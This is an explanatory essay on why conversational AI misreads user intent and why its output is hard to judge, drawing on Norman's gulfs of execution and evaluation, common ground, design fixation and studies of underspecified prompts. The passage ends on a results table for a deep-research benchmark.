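# Why conversational AI misses what users mean, and why its output is hard to check against their goals

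## The steps between wanting something and getting it from a language model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer text with text. Most people use such models through chat services like OpenAI's ChatGPT, where they type a request in ordinary language and get back a letter, a summary or a piece of code. Starting is easy because there is no command language to learn and there are hardly any menus, but the user still has to decide what to ask for, put it into words, notice a misreading and judge the result. Human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use machines, described much of this work decades before chat models existed, and its terms still apply with some adjustments.

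### One request and its parts

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor". A model can write a toast from that, but it would probably suit any Taylor. A longer version of the request explains that Taylor is the user's best friend and is retiring, and asks for a heartwarming toast, about five minutes long, with a humorous twist and good wishes for Taylor's golf.

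The *goal* here is the state of affairs the user wants, such as a party where the guests enjoy the toast. *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) defines a goal as the state a person wishes to achieve, and an intention as the decision to act to achieve it. Subramonyam and colleagues, writing about language models, use "intention" for the mental step that turns an abstract wish into something one can carry out, which also requires knowing what to do and how. In this sense, the *intention* for the toast is a worked-out idea, such as a five-minute speech that opens with a joke about golf and has something sincere in the middle. The *prompt* is the text the user types. The *interpretation* is the reading of the prompt that the model acts on, whether or not it states that reading. The *output* is what the model returns, and each message from either side is a *turn*.

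A request can go wrong between any two of these steps. A user who wants to make an audience laugh may not have decided what the audience should laugh at, or may have decided but left it out of the prompt.

Prompts can have two defects that are easy to confuse. A prompt is *ambiguous* when its wording has more than one meaning. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) gives the example of a man "in the grip of a vice", who either has a bad habit or has part of his body stuck in a tool. "A toast for Taylor" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a toast in Taylor's honour or one for Taylor to deliver. A prompt is *underspecified* when it omits information needed to identify what the user wants, even if its wording is clear. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) use the request "Write a TODO app", which is easy to understand but leaves open the programming language,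 the platform and the features. Choosing between readings is enough to resolve an ambiguity, but underspecification calls for new information, which often only the user has. Even a longer prompt may lack it. The longer toast request, for instance, omits the stories that the guests know and whether Taylor is glad to be retiring.

*Correctness* means that the output's statements are true or, for code, that it works. *Fit* means that the output serves the user's goal. A toast can get Taylor's employer and years of service right and still bore everyone, and a working TODO app can lack the one feature its owner needed.

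### Norman's seven stages, for a letter and for a toast

Norman divides using a system into seven stages. A person sets a goal, forms an intention, specifies a sequence of actions and executes it, then perceives the state of the system, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal and the intention. Norman offers this as an approximation. In practice, people skip stages, repeat them and take them out of order, and they sometimes start from an event, such as an alarm, instead of a goal.

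Norman's example is a letter written on a 1980s word processor, which kept visible formatting commands in the text file. The writer's goal is to convey a message to the recipient. A printed draft doesn't look right, so the writer forms the intention to improve its appearance, which is too vague to act on. The writer narrows this to changing the indented paragraphs to block paragraphs, and then to replacing every ".pp" in the file with ".sp". The writer can then work out the editing commands and type them. Checking the result requires a further intention, to format and print the file. The writer then evaluates the printout from the lowest level up, checking first whether the paragraphs changed and then whether the letter looks better.

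The *gulf of execution* is Norman's term for the distance between what a user intends and the actions a system allows. In the letter, it covers everything between "improve the appearance" and ".sp". The *gulf of evaluation* is the effort of finding out what the system did and whether it served the goal. A designer can narrow either gulf by making the system work more like the way people think about the task, and a user can do so by learning to think in the system's terms.

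*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) shows how much the display matters for evaluation. An operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising, but the meter shows only the current level, so the operator has to watch it over time and compute the rate mentally. Displaying the rate removes that work. What-you-see-is-what-you-get editors similarly spare Norman's letter writer from having to format and print a file to learn what a command did. The table compares the letter, written in such an editor, with the toast.

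| Stage | Letter in a word processor | Toast from a chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing the goal | A letter that makes a good impression | A toast that pleases the room |
| Forming the intention | Change indented paragraphs to block paragraphs | Settle length, tone and stories, or leave them open |
| Specifying the actions | Find the right paragraph setting | Choose the words of the prompt |
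| Executing them | Select the text and click | Type and send |
| Perceiving the result | See the paragraphs shift | Read several hundred words of new text |
| Interpreting it | Recognise that the indents have gone | Work out how the model took the request |
| Evaluating it | Decide whether the letter looks better | Decide whether the guests will laugh, and whether another attempt would be funnier |

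Typing a request narrows the gulf of execution because the user can stay close to the language of the goal. The request for a toast needs no command like ".sp". Subramonyam and colleagues even say that with language models the intentions *are* the actions. In 1985, Hutchins and colleagues saw this advantage in higher-level languages that let people state a task in its own terms and leave the translation to the machine. But they also saw that a language that matches one domain closely loses generality, so tasks outside the domain become difficult or impossible to express. Chat models have largely escaped that trade-off, since the same text box accepts a request for a toast, a tax question and a request for a program.

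The gulf remains, however, because in Norman's account the first step across it is forming the intention, and the text box does not help with that step. Subramonyam and colleagues observe that HCI research mostly took the intention as given, because a designer seldom needs to know why someone clicked "Bold". They call what this research left out the "gulf of envisioning", the difficulty of knowing in advance what the task should be, how to instruct the model and what output to expect.

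Meanwhile, the gulf of evaluation can widen. A formatting command has one effect, which the user can predict and see, but a prompt has an open-ended range of possible outputs, and the same prompt may produce a different toast on the next attempt. No single toast is the right one, so the user can only compare the result with a goal that may still be vague. Writers usually find out what they want by planning and drafting, and a user who skipped those steps missed that chance. Subramonyam and colleagues claim only that the gulf *may* increase, and they base this on theories of how people act and write, not on measurements. The difficulty of evaluation also depends heavily on the task. Terry and colleagues point out that people can review a generated image quickly, while a coding model may produce hundreds of lines in seconds, which the user then has to assess.

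### What people rely on when they ask each other

A friend who hears "Write a toast for Taylor" gets the same five words as the model but can do far more with them. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, would attribute this to *common ground*, which is what both people in a conversation know and know that they share. The friend knows Taylor and has probably heard about the party. People also add to their common ground as they talk, through a process that Clark and Brennan call *grounding*. A speaker says something, and the partner gives some evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, an "uh huh", a fitting reply or continued attention. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. They need to believe only that she has understood well enough for current purposes.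 Clark and Brennan add that people try to minimise their combined work. It often takes less work for the speaker to say something rough and the listener to help repair it than for the speaker to prepare a perfect request, so the short toast request is efficient between friends.

Grice explains how listeners infer more than the words say. Talk is normally cooperative, so a listener can presume that the speaker gives as much information as the purpose requires and no more (the maxim of quantity), tries to say what is true (quality), keeps to what is relevant (relation) and avoids obscurity (manner). The same expectations apply when two people mend a car: if one needs four screws, the other should hand over four, not two or six. These presumptions let people mean more than they say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of "Could you close the door?", which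 people usually respond to by closing the door, though it is worded as a question. A friend can likewise infer from the brevity of the toast request that the speaker thinks the rest is obvious.

A chat model starts with some of these resources. Its training text is full of toasts and indirect requests, so it can supply what a toast usually contains and respond sensibly to an indirect request. But it lacks the personal part of common ground. It has only the information about Taylor and the guests that the prompt contains, unless the service carries over notes from earlier chats. Typed chat also lacks several things that Clark and Brennan list for face-to-face talk, including shared surroundings, sight and hearing, so neither the user nor the model can tell from a puzzled look, partway through a message, that the other hasn't understood. However, both can go back to the written record.

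Limited evidence suggests that users check for misunderstandings less often with an AI than with a person, although checking more often could help them compensate. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites research in which people in conversation initiate a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, and a 2016 study in which they were less likely to do so when they knew they were addressing an artificial agent. That study long predates current chat models, and habits may have changed since. Abbaschian's main concern is misreadings that neither side notices. In a hypothetical example, a head of state tells an AI assistant to prepare correspondence to a defence ministry without specifying whether the ministry should act or only prepare to act. The assistant chooses the more consequential reading, and nothing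 in the exchange shows that another reading was possible.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman found a related limit in office machines. Her *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) grew out of a doctoral dissertation built around a study at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, according to Duguid's *On rereading* (2013). *Lessons from Lucy Suchman*, a collection of quotations, describes how two computer scientists spent an hour and a half at a photocopier and filled the room with paper without getting one two-sided print. It also quotes her observation that the machine had access to only a very small part of what its users were visibly doing. Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* illustrates the consequence with a paper jam, after which the copier's instructions call for all the pages again in their original order, even though the user knows that only the last page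 needs copying. A chat model receives far more language than a copier did, but Suchman's observation still holds. The model receives the prompt without access to the evening the user spent looking through old photographs of Taylor or the user's wince at the second paragraph.

### Agreeing on the task, the process and the result

In Norman's model, the user chooses the operations. A person who asks a language model for a toast or an app describes an outcome and leaves the operations to the system, so the two may also need to agree on how the system does the work. Terry and colleagues therefore divide the interaction into three kinds of alignment. They use "alignment" to mean agreement between a user and an AI system about a particular piece of work, a much narrower sense than the word often has in AI safety.

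*Specification alignment* is agreement on what the system should produce. Before writing the TODO app, a coding assistant might say that it will use JavaScript and HTML and include functions to add and delete items, so that the user can object. The assistant can also correct the user's expectations, for example by warning that it cannot write in a programming language missing from its training data. *Process alignment* is agreement on how the system should do the work, such as which code libraries it uses. *Evaluation alignment* covers the help a user gets in assessing the output, such as comments in the code or a test run in a sealed-off environment. Terry and colleagues distinguish verifying an output from understanding it, and they consider understanding a much stronger requirement. Anyone can confirm that the app deletes an item, even without the training needed to follow the code that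 deletes it.

Specification falls mainly under Norman's gulf of execution, and assessing the output mainly under his gulf of evaluation. Process falls under both, since a user may want to steer the steps beforehand and inspect them afterwards. Terry and colleagues discuss a spreadsheet assistant by Liu and colleagues (2023) that serves all these purposes with a single feature. It generates code from a request, converts the code back into step-by-step descriptions in plain language, and lets the user edit the descriptions to regenerate the code. The descriptions let the user see how the system interpreted the request, change the steps, and check the result. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study found them useful for understanding and debugging the code.

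Terry and colleagues recommend agreement before the system acts when an action is costly, affects safety or cannot be undone. When a wrong attempt does little harm, it may be quicker to let the model try first, for example by drafting a toast, and then ask for changes. They illustrate these design arguments with case studies of existing image and coding tools, but did not test them in an experiment of their own.

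*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) later used this division to argue that scores for a model's responses miss failures that arise in use. If a model's answers are correct but its users cannot verify them, the model fails at evaluation alignment, regardless of its truthfulness score.

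## Deciding what to ask for

A coding assistant can show its plan for a TODO app and invite objections, but users can object only if they have a view on it. Many people open a chat window with a goal, such as a toast that pleases the room, but no worked-out idea of how to reach it. Older software seldom let them get far without one. Subramonyam and colleagues describe someone writing an encyclopedia article on chocolate who is about to type a very long heading about the ethics of cacao farming, pictures how it will look on the page, and shortens it. The writer had to decide what the heading should say before typing it. With a chat model, users can type only the goal, skip this planning, and still get several hundred words back.

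### Three things the user may not know

The gulf of envisioning comes down to three questions that a user may be unable to answer.

*What should the task be?* A request for a one-page summary of a two-page text leaves open which points to put first, which nuances to keep and which details to drop. Few people have made those choices before they ask. Familiar tasks can be just as hard to spell out, because people remember many of the steps only while doing them. Subramonyam and colleagues mention the classroom exercise of writing instructions for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one.

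Users have to decide how to word a request. Small changes in wording can change the output considerably, and users mostly learn which changes matter by trial and error.

*What should I expect back?* A user who has never pictured a good result can't easily tell whether a dull draft is the best the model can do or a better request would improve it.

The 2024 paper calls the first gap the "capability gap", the second the "instruction gap" and the third the "intentionality gap". *Envisioning* (Subramonyam and Seifert, 2025) uses the same names but swaps the first and third.

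Subramonyam and colleagues built this theory from cognitive science and earlier studies of prompting, and used it to analyse three interfaces: ChatGPT, the code editor Cursor, and Spellburst, a research tool for artists who make images with code. For each one, they listed the features that might narrow each gap. ChatGPT's opening page, for example, suggested tasks too broad to help anyone plan a particular piece of work. Its custom instructions, standing notes about the user and the kind of answer they like, helped only people who could foresee what they would want. The team drew design recommendations from a looser survey of 12 systems. They did not observe anyone using these tools, so the paper explains where people could get stuck but not how often they do. The 2025 version draws on records of people working with generative AI, though the published abstract gives no figures.

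### The toast, drafted and requested

Suppose the user writes the toast themselves. In Hayes and Flower's model of writing, which Subramonyam and colleagues borrow, writers move back and forth between planning, putting ideas into words and reviewing the result. While planning, the user goes through twenty years of stories. They first write up the obvious one, about a golf trip, but it takes two minutes to explain and makes fun of a colleague who will be in the room. A smaller story, about the night Taylor drove across town to help with a flooded kitchen, takes four sentences, and the user realises that this is what the guests ought to hear. Rereading the draft, the user doubts a line about finally relaxing, because Taylor has been dreading the last day at work. The user now has a toast and a much better idea of what they wanted from it.

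The user who types only the goal gets a competent speech about hard work, well-earned rest and golf. The line about rest might sound wrong to them on the screen, as it did on paper, and then they would learn something from the draft. They are less likely to think of the flooded kitchen, because nothing in the draft leads to it. Subramonyam and colleagues suspect that users who skip the planning will rely too heavily on the model's version and avoid comparing it with their own goals.

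Their evidence that such exploring pays off is an early study of artists making still-life drawings. Those who handled and rearranged the objects and tried different viewpoints made drawings that experts rated as better and more original, and they had more recognition and income years later. But the artists chose how they worked, so perhaps the better ones simply explored more.

### Planning first or asking first

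Subramonyam and colleagues describe three paths from a goal to an output. On the shortest, the user states the goal and accepts the output. This is often sensible, because further thought is wasted if an adequate toast will do. On the second, the user first envisions the work by thinking through how they would write the speech, then specifies its topics, structure, length and tone in the prompt. On the third, the user works with a dedicated tool. They may take a rough draft into a word processor, or use software for that kind of writing, which can detect that a request leaves out the audience and prompt the user to add it.

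In the first two paths, the user either "batches" decisions into one careful prompt or makes them a few at a time in response to drafts. Batching saves rounds of reading and rewording. It also protects the user's view of the subject, since each draft from the model may move the toast a little further from what the user feels about Taylor. This protection matters most when the subject is personal. But planning mentally is tiring, and the user can't foresee how the model will read every phrase. Some decisions are also much easier to make with a draft in view.

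Subramonyam and colleagues' main worry about starting from a draft is *fixation*, the tendency to stay close to an early example or idea and neglect alternatives. A user who sees a golf-themed toast may spend six turns improving the golf jokes and never consider a toast without golf. The researchers expect people with the vaguest intentions to be most prone to fixation.

Fixation is well documented among designers. In experiments by Jansson and Smith, people who saw an example solution produced about as many designs as people who saw none, but their designs resembled the example more closely. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) added an AI image generator to this kind of experiment in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*. They asked 60 people with some experience of visual design to sketch as many chatbot avatars as they could in 20 minutes.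 Everyone saw an example avatar with 14 distinctive features. A third worked unaided, a third could search Google Images, and a third could use Midjourney as it was in May 2023.

Participants who used Midjourney copied more of the example's features than those who worked unaided. The team estimated that a typical sketch contained roughly 4.9 of the 14 features with Midjourney, against 3.3 without help. The Midjourney sketches were also slightly less original and probably less varied. But image search led to nearly as much copying, at about 4.6 features, so most of the harm may come from looking at finished pictures of any kind. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues also describe "fixation displacement", based on the interviews and the order of the sketches, in which participants stopped fixating on the example but became fixated on the AI's images instead.

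That last observation is the most similar to the toast, but it is the least quantified part of the study. The copying scores measure how closely participants stuck to an example the researchers supplied, and sketching avatars under a time limit is different from revising a speech. The experiment makes it plausible that people fixate on a model's first draft, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in writing.

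### Older accounts of needs that people cannot state

Reference librarians knew long before chat models that the first question a person asks is often a poor guide to what they need. Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) distinguished four levels of need. The *visceral* need is unexpressed, a "vague sort of dissatisfaction", as quoted in INFLIBNET's *Models of Information Seeking Behavior*. The *conscious* need comes out as a rambling description, and the *formalized* need as a clear statement. The *compromised* need is the question the person actually puts to the library, worded to suit how the library organises its material. For example, someone worried about a parent's memory might ask where the psychology books are.

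A good librarian works backwards from the compromised question, and Taylor listed what the interview should bring out: the subject, the person's motivation, their personal characteristics, how the inquiry relates to the way the files are organised, and what sort of answer they expect. The four levels are a way of thinking about questions that Taylor carried over from earlier work, and the research in the 1968 article did not test them.

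Belkin and colleagues described a related difficulty in 1982, which they called an *anomalous state of knowledge*. A National University of Singapore course slide (2003) defines it as a state in which people cannot specify precisely what would meet their need. This is partly because people look for information when they lack some knowledge, and they may need that same knowledge to make a precise request.

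In *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*, Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani (2024) apply the four levels to language models. They argue that traditional search engines serve people who have reached a formalized or compromised need. A language model might also help with the earlier levels by accepting half-formed questions and suggesting related topics, though they call these possibilities speculative. A chat model does seem to spare people most of the compromise, since they no longer have to match a catalogue's terms. But it doesn't automatically help with a visceral need. A librarian would ask why the person wants the psychology books, whereas a chat model may simply recommend some.

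Research on *constructed preferences* also casts doubt on an assumption these accounts share, that a need exists before anyone finds words for it. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic argued that people often have no existing preference to report and form one when asked to choose. In experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small win over one with a slim chance of a large win, but then asked a higher price for the second bet. If a preference can depend on whether people are asked to choose or to set a price, a user's idea of a good toast may well depend on which toast they read first.

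### Whether a vague start is a failure

Arguably, none of this is a defect in the user. Designers have long held that a problem and its solution develop together, so people find out what they need by making and examining possible answers. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) applies this idea to language models. In its hypothetical example, a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and finds the draft somehow wrong. The model asks what tone the user would like, and the user doesn't know. The next draft is too emotional, and the one after that is too distant. After seeing both, the user realizes they want an essay that reveals something personal while keeping its emotions in check. More planning at the outset might not have led them to that answer.

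Kim and colleagues turn the idea into a formal model. At turn *t* the user has a set of intents *I(t)*, such as "a poem" and "includes an animal". Around it lies a set of refinements *R(I(t))*, such as "the animal is a pet", which the user would adopt on meeting them but cannot yet ask for. The update rule is

*I(t+1) = I(t) ∪ {those refinements in R(I(t)) that the model's response engages}*.

A response engages a refinement by asking about it directly or by showing something that satisfies it. For example, a picture of a dog may lead the user to realise that they want a pet. If the response engages none of the refinements, the user learns nothing from that turn. The flooded kitchen is a good example, because the user would recognise the wish at once but no draft happens to bring it up.

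The team built simulated users on this plan and trained two small language models to help those users discover their intents. The trained models generally did better than the originals, mainly by offering several options while the simulated user was vague and settling on one as the user's wishes became clearer. One base model, Llama, did worse when instructed to support discovery, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. That finding partly reflects the design, since the simulated users can't volunteer an intent before the model brings it up.

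Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of a model. The share who rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10 was 84% with the trained model, 80% with the untrained model and 72% with the untrained model plus instructions. With about 25 people per version, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. The comments are more informative. Some participants felt the trained model had anticipated their thoughts, while others found its options overwhelming or rather standardised.

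The team also checked how often people reversed a preference during the conversation and found reversals in only 4 of the 75. This supports their assumption that people mostly refine what they want. But people who had become attached to the first draft would also show few reversals, so we can't tell from the count whether people were discovering what they wanted or fixating on that draft.

The objection is largely right. It is normal to begin with a vague request, and even in the Hayes and Flower model, writers discover their aims as they write. But the objection doesn't show that reading a draft is as good as writing one. People who write their own draft make each choice and come across their own material along the way, while people who read a model's draft can react only to what is there. The draft also has some influence on what they want. Kim and colleagues' formal model leaves out users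 who start with no direction, but they acknowledge that such users may form their intents entirely in the interaction, which gives the AI more influence over what those intents become.

The number of drafts probably matters too. *IdeaBlocks* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who developed several ideas in parallel explored more widely and fixated less than people who refined one. Three short toasts would therefore be a better start for an undecided user than one polished toast. The three would have to differ in substance, though, and Kim and colleagues found that even their trained models offered too little variety.

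### Three reasons why a detail is missing

Part of the disagreement goes away when we ask why a detail is missing from a request. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 papers on interactive AI systems, published between 2016 and August 2026, and classifies how each system treats the user's intent. Its taxonomy has six facets: how broad the intent is, what kind of gap it leaves, how firmly the user holds it, how directly the user expresses it, who shaped it, and how long the system keeps acting on it. The gap is the most relevant facet for vague requests, and it comes in three kinds.

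| Why the detail is missing | Example from the toast | What systems in the review tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| *Underconstrained*: any reasonable choice would satisfy the user | Whether the speech says "colleagues" or "workmates" | Fill in a default that the user can edit, or offer a setting |
| *Underexpressed*: the user has an answer in mind but has not conveyed it | The speech must not mention Taylor's first marriage | Propose a reading to confirm or correct, or ask a specific question |
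| *Indeterminate*: the user has no answer yet but would accept some options and reject others | Whether to joke about Taylor's dread of retiring | Show candidates, or explore the matter in open conversation |

Vagueness does no harm in the first row and is a natural starting point in the third. In the second row it is a failure of communication, because the user has left something out of the request. The same follow-up question can also have a different effect in each row. "Should the speech mention Taylor's family?" gets a quick answer from a user who has already decided, and may start an undecided one thinking. The prompt may look the same in all three cases, which makes it hard for a system to tell them apart.

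Ram and colleagues found that systems for every kind of gap very often produce something first and then let the user react. Generating candidates takes little effort, and people often find it easier to recognise what they want than to describe it. But users who already know what they want may find it tedious to look through options. Most systems also use a single technique throughout, even though a user may start undecided and end with one small correction to make.

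The review covers research systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, so it is a poor guide to how common each kind of gap is among the public. Ram and colleagues also classified the assumptions about users built into each design, because a paper's description of a system doesn't show what its users had in mind.

### Tools for working out an intention

*ToMigo* (Hegemann, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system for graphic design that helps users who haven't decided what they want. The user supplies a short brief and some reference images, and the system builds a "design concept graph". Each node holds one decision, such as the mood, art style or colours, and the links between nodes give reasons, such as that bright colours support a playful mood. The user can edit, delete or lock any decision, and the system asks about aspects the user hasn't mentioned.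 In effect, the user gets a draft of their intention to react to, as well as a draft of the design.

Hegemann and colleagues first tested whether the graph captured what people wanted. Participants wrote a brief, chose reference images and then listed the key features their design should have. Across 280 design ideas, they rated the graph's fit with their vision at 4.22 out of 5 on average. Images generated from the graph scored 3.98, no better than the 4.02 for images generated straight from the brief.

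About half (49%) of the key features appeared explicitly in the brief and another 35% were implied, but 16% contradicted the brief, were unrelated to it or were at most weakly implied by it. Participants listed the features before they saw any generated design, so the procedure doesn't support Hegemann and colleagues' interpretation that intentions shift as people work with generated designs. Some participants may have thought of new requirements while listing the features, and others may have left requirements they already had in mind out of the brief.

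The second study looked at the process of designing. Hegemann and colleagues gave 32 people up to 15 minutes each to create a design of their own choosing. One group used ToMigo, and the other used a similar-looking interface with an ordinary chat model and no graph. Afterwards, participants rated statements about each of the three gaps and about envisioning in general, and gave an interview. The analysis excludes one participant, whose answers in the questionnaire and interview were contradictory. The groups differed most clearly on the first gap, what the task should be. ToMigo's users agreed more strongly that the system had helped them work out how to generate the best possible design (mean 3.88 against 3.07, p = 0.01). The groups did not differ significantly on the other gaps.

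This is weak evidence for the tool. With eight statements to compare, one is fairly likely to show a difference by chance, and the team, which includes Subramonyam, wrote the questionnaire itself because no standard measure existed. The interviews are more informative about how ToMigo might help. Several participants said the list of decisions drew their attention to things they would not have thought of, such as textures, or gave them words for what they wanted. One said their overall idea was clear from the start and the tool helped with the details. Two complained about too many decisions on the screen.

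A participant in the comparison group came closer to the experience that Subramonyam and colleagues worry about. They had planned a poster with a bar on a beach, but after seeing the first generated image, they decided that a bar on the beach wasn't realistic and accepted the system's version. They said their intention finally became to express a relaxing atmosphere, and they thought the change was for the better. An outsider can't tell whether the image helped them find a better idea or led them to give up their own.

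IdeaBlocks lets designers say how vague they want to be. Choi and colleagues watched seven people use image generators and concluded that a wish to explore has three parts: the *property* to vary, the *direction* in which to look and the *range*, or how far to stray. A mascot designer might choose the character as the property and music as the direction, then move a slider towards atypical results. Designers can save these combinations and reuse them in other projects. Twelve designers who used both IdeaBlocks and a baseline tool looked at 2.13 times as many images with IdeaBlocks, and the images were 12.5% more diverse by an automatic measure. More exploring should help against fixation, but these figures don't show that the designers ended up closer to what they wanted.

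*IntentFlow* (Yoonsu Kim, Kihoon Son and colleagues, 2026), a paper on writing tools, reviews 46 HCI papers and identifies four things people need help with: articulating an intent, exploring alternatives, managing intents over time, and keeping the system's understanding in step with their own. A writing tool that supports all four led its 12 test users to spend less of their time on repeated corrections and more on checking and refining, with less effort and frustration. Ram and colleagues point out that this review divides up the process of communicating an intent, whereas their own facets describe the intent itself. A tool can therefore help people articulate an intent without taking into account whether they have already formed it.

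Ram and colleagues found that almost none of the 198 systems distinguishes a tentative wish from a firm decision, so a user who says the toast could perhaps mention golf gets the same treatment as one who insists on it. They also found that few systems record who contributed what, and they warn of *induced* intents, in which people come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea. One exception they name is CoExploreDS, a design tool that uses the fill of each element to show whether the user or the system wrote it.

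## Writing the request and what people leave out

Suppose the user has decided that the toast should tell the flooded-kitchen story and avoid mentioning well-earned rest. Neither decision reaches the model until the user types it. Older computer systems made requests hard to write because users had to find the exact word the designer had picked. Chat models accept almost any wording, and the serious mistakes now tend to come from facts that users leave out.

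### From finding the word to judging the detail

In the 1980s, someone who wanted to get rid of a file had to know whether the system called this "delete", "remove" or "erase". In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously choose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, two people favoured the same word less than 20% of the time. Simulations showed that a system relying on one word chosen by its designer would fail 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations. Choosing a better word would hardly help, because no single word covered more than a small share of people's attempts. The remedy was to accept many words for each thing. In a passage quoted by the blogger Patrick Durusau, the team reports that rich lists of aliases could raise success rates three- to fivefold.

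A language model handles far more wordings than any alias list. It will treat "toast", "speech" and "a few words" for a retirement party as much the same request. But people still have to work out what to say. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave people without AI expertise a tool for designing a chatbot by writing instructions to a language model. The participants tried changes as they thought of them and seldom tested them systematically. They tended to overgeneralise from what they saw and expected the model to take instruction the way a person does.

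*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023), the study behind the spreadsheet assistant described earlier, focuses on one part of this difficulty, called *abstraction matching*. The user already knows what they want, but has to express it at a level of detail that the system can reliably turn into the right action. For instance, a cook who doesn't want an overcooked egg has to ask a voice assistant for a two-minute timer. Earlier systems often rejected requests they couldn't handle, so users at least knew to try again. A language model produces output for almost any request, so users find it harder to learn which requests work. Liu and colleagues therefore call the matching "fuzzy".

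In one study, 24 people used a language model to solve three spreadsheet problems without seeing the code it wrote. One problem was to find how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won. When participants asked this in nearly those words, the system could count the games *played* in New Orleans, because the spreadsheet had a column for the host city. Asking about the "New Orleans Saints" or naming the "Winner" column fixed this. Everyone eventually solved every problem, after an average of two to five queries each. When participants added detail to a failed query, they most often named the column to use (104 times) or explained how to do the calculation (95 times).

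Half the participants also saw the assistant's editable descriptions of its code. They needed no fewer queries than the other half, who had general advice on wording, but they were better at recognising a partly correct answer and building on it.

### Whether the words or the facts are at fault

People who get a bad result often blame their wording. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) found that 120 beginning programmers struggled to write and edit prompts, and that the students saw wording as a major obstacle. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether wording was the problem.

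Lucchetti and colleagues studied 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each taken one programming course. Students saw a few examples of what a program should produce and described the program in words. A model then wrote the code, the platform ran it on the examples, and the student could revise the description or give up. To test whether wording mattered, the researchers exchanged near-synonyms in the prompts, such as "integer" and "whole number", and had two newer models write code from the prompts before and after each swap. Some of the 65 swaps made prompts less likely to work, but replacing students' loose terms with standard ones rarely helped. To test whether missing information mattered, experienced programming teachers listed the facts each problem required and marked which ones each prompt contained. Prompts that lacked one of these facts almost always failed.

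In one problem, the program had to add up a grocery bill with sales tax. A student described the arithmetic correctly, but the code failed some of the tests. The student then added that the result should have no more than two decimal places, and the code passed. Another student never mentioned rounding. They made a trivial change, then added detail to their description of the shopping list, which was already good enough, and finally gave up.

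The list of necessary facts came partly from looking at successful prompts, so some of the link between missing facts and failure follows from how the list was made. The experiment with swapped terms doesn't have this weakness, so it is the better evidence that students were wrong to blame their vocabulary.

The vocabulary problem has therefore shrunk a good deal, but it remains when the user's term is less specific than the precise one. "Whole number" gives a model about as much information as "integer", but "a fungus" gives it much less than the name of a species. A user who doesn't know the name may be unable to supply the missing information. Liu and colleagues also expected abstraction matching to remain a problem as models improved, because people would use them for more complex and riskier work.

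### What researchers left out of their first questions

A *deep research agent* is a language model that plans a series of searches, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people leave out when they ask such an agent a question. For two weeks, three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science asked an agent called DR Tulu questions from their own work. If a report didn't meet their expectations, they rewrote the question and resubmitted it until they were satisfied.

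In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final question contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked *scope* (such as a period, place or population), 37% lacked precise *terminology*, and 33% lacked *preferences* (such as criteria for a comparison or a format for the answer). About a fifth lacked more than one of these.

The percentages are rough because they come from only three researchers. They also cover only questions that failed the first time, so they don't show how often a short question is good enough. And the researchers may not have known some of the missing information when they wrote the first question. For example, someone who learned a technical term from the first report and used it in the next question couldn't have included it earlier.

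Wen and colleagues then built a test, UNDERSPEC-DR, by making good questions vaguer in the same three ways. They had a language model rewrite questions from three existing benchmarks to remove the scope, replace technical terms with generic ones ("non-aspirin NSAIDs" became "pain relievers"), or remove the preferences. A fourth version combined all three changes. Two of the researchers checked the rewrites and corrected some. To see whether such rewrites looked natural, the team also made these changes to the final questions from the real pairs and asked another model to distinguish the results from the questions people had first typed. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, where guessing would give 50%.

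Three agents answered the questions: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. A further model graded how well each answer covered what the *complete* question asked for. The effect of an omission is

*Δ = the average over all q of [S(a(q′); q) − S(a(q); q)]*,

where *q* is the complete question, *q′* is the damaged version, *a* is the agent's answer and *S* is the score for covering what *q* asks for. Even an excellent answer to the damaged question loses marks if the person behind the original question needed something else.

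The table gives average scores, out of 1, on ResearchQA, the largest of the three sets.

| Version of the question | DR Tulu | GPT-5.4 with tools | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Preferences removed | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Scope removed | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Technical terms made generic | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| All three | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

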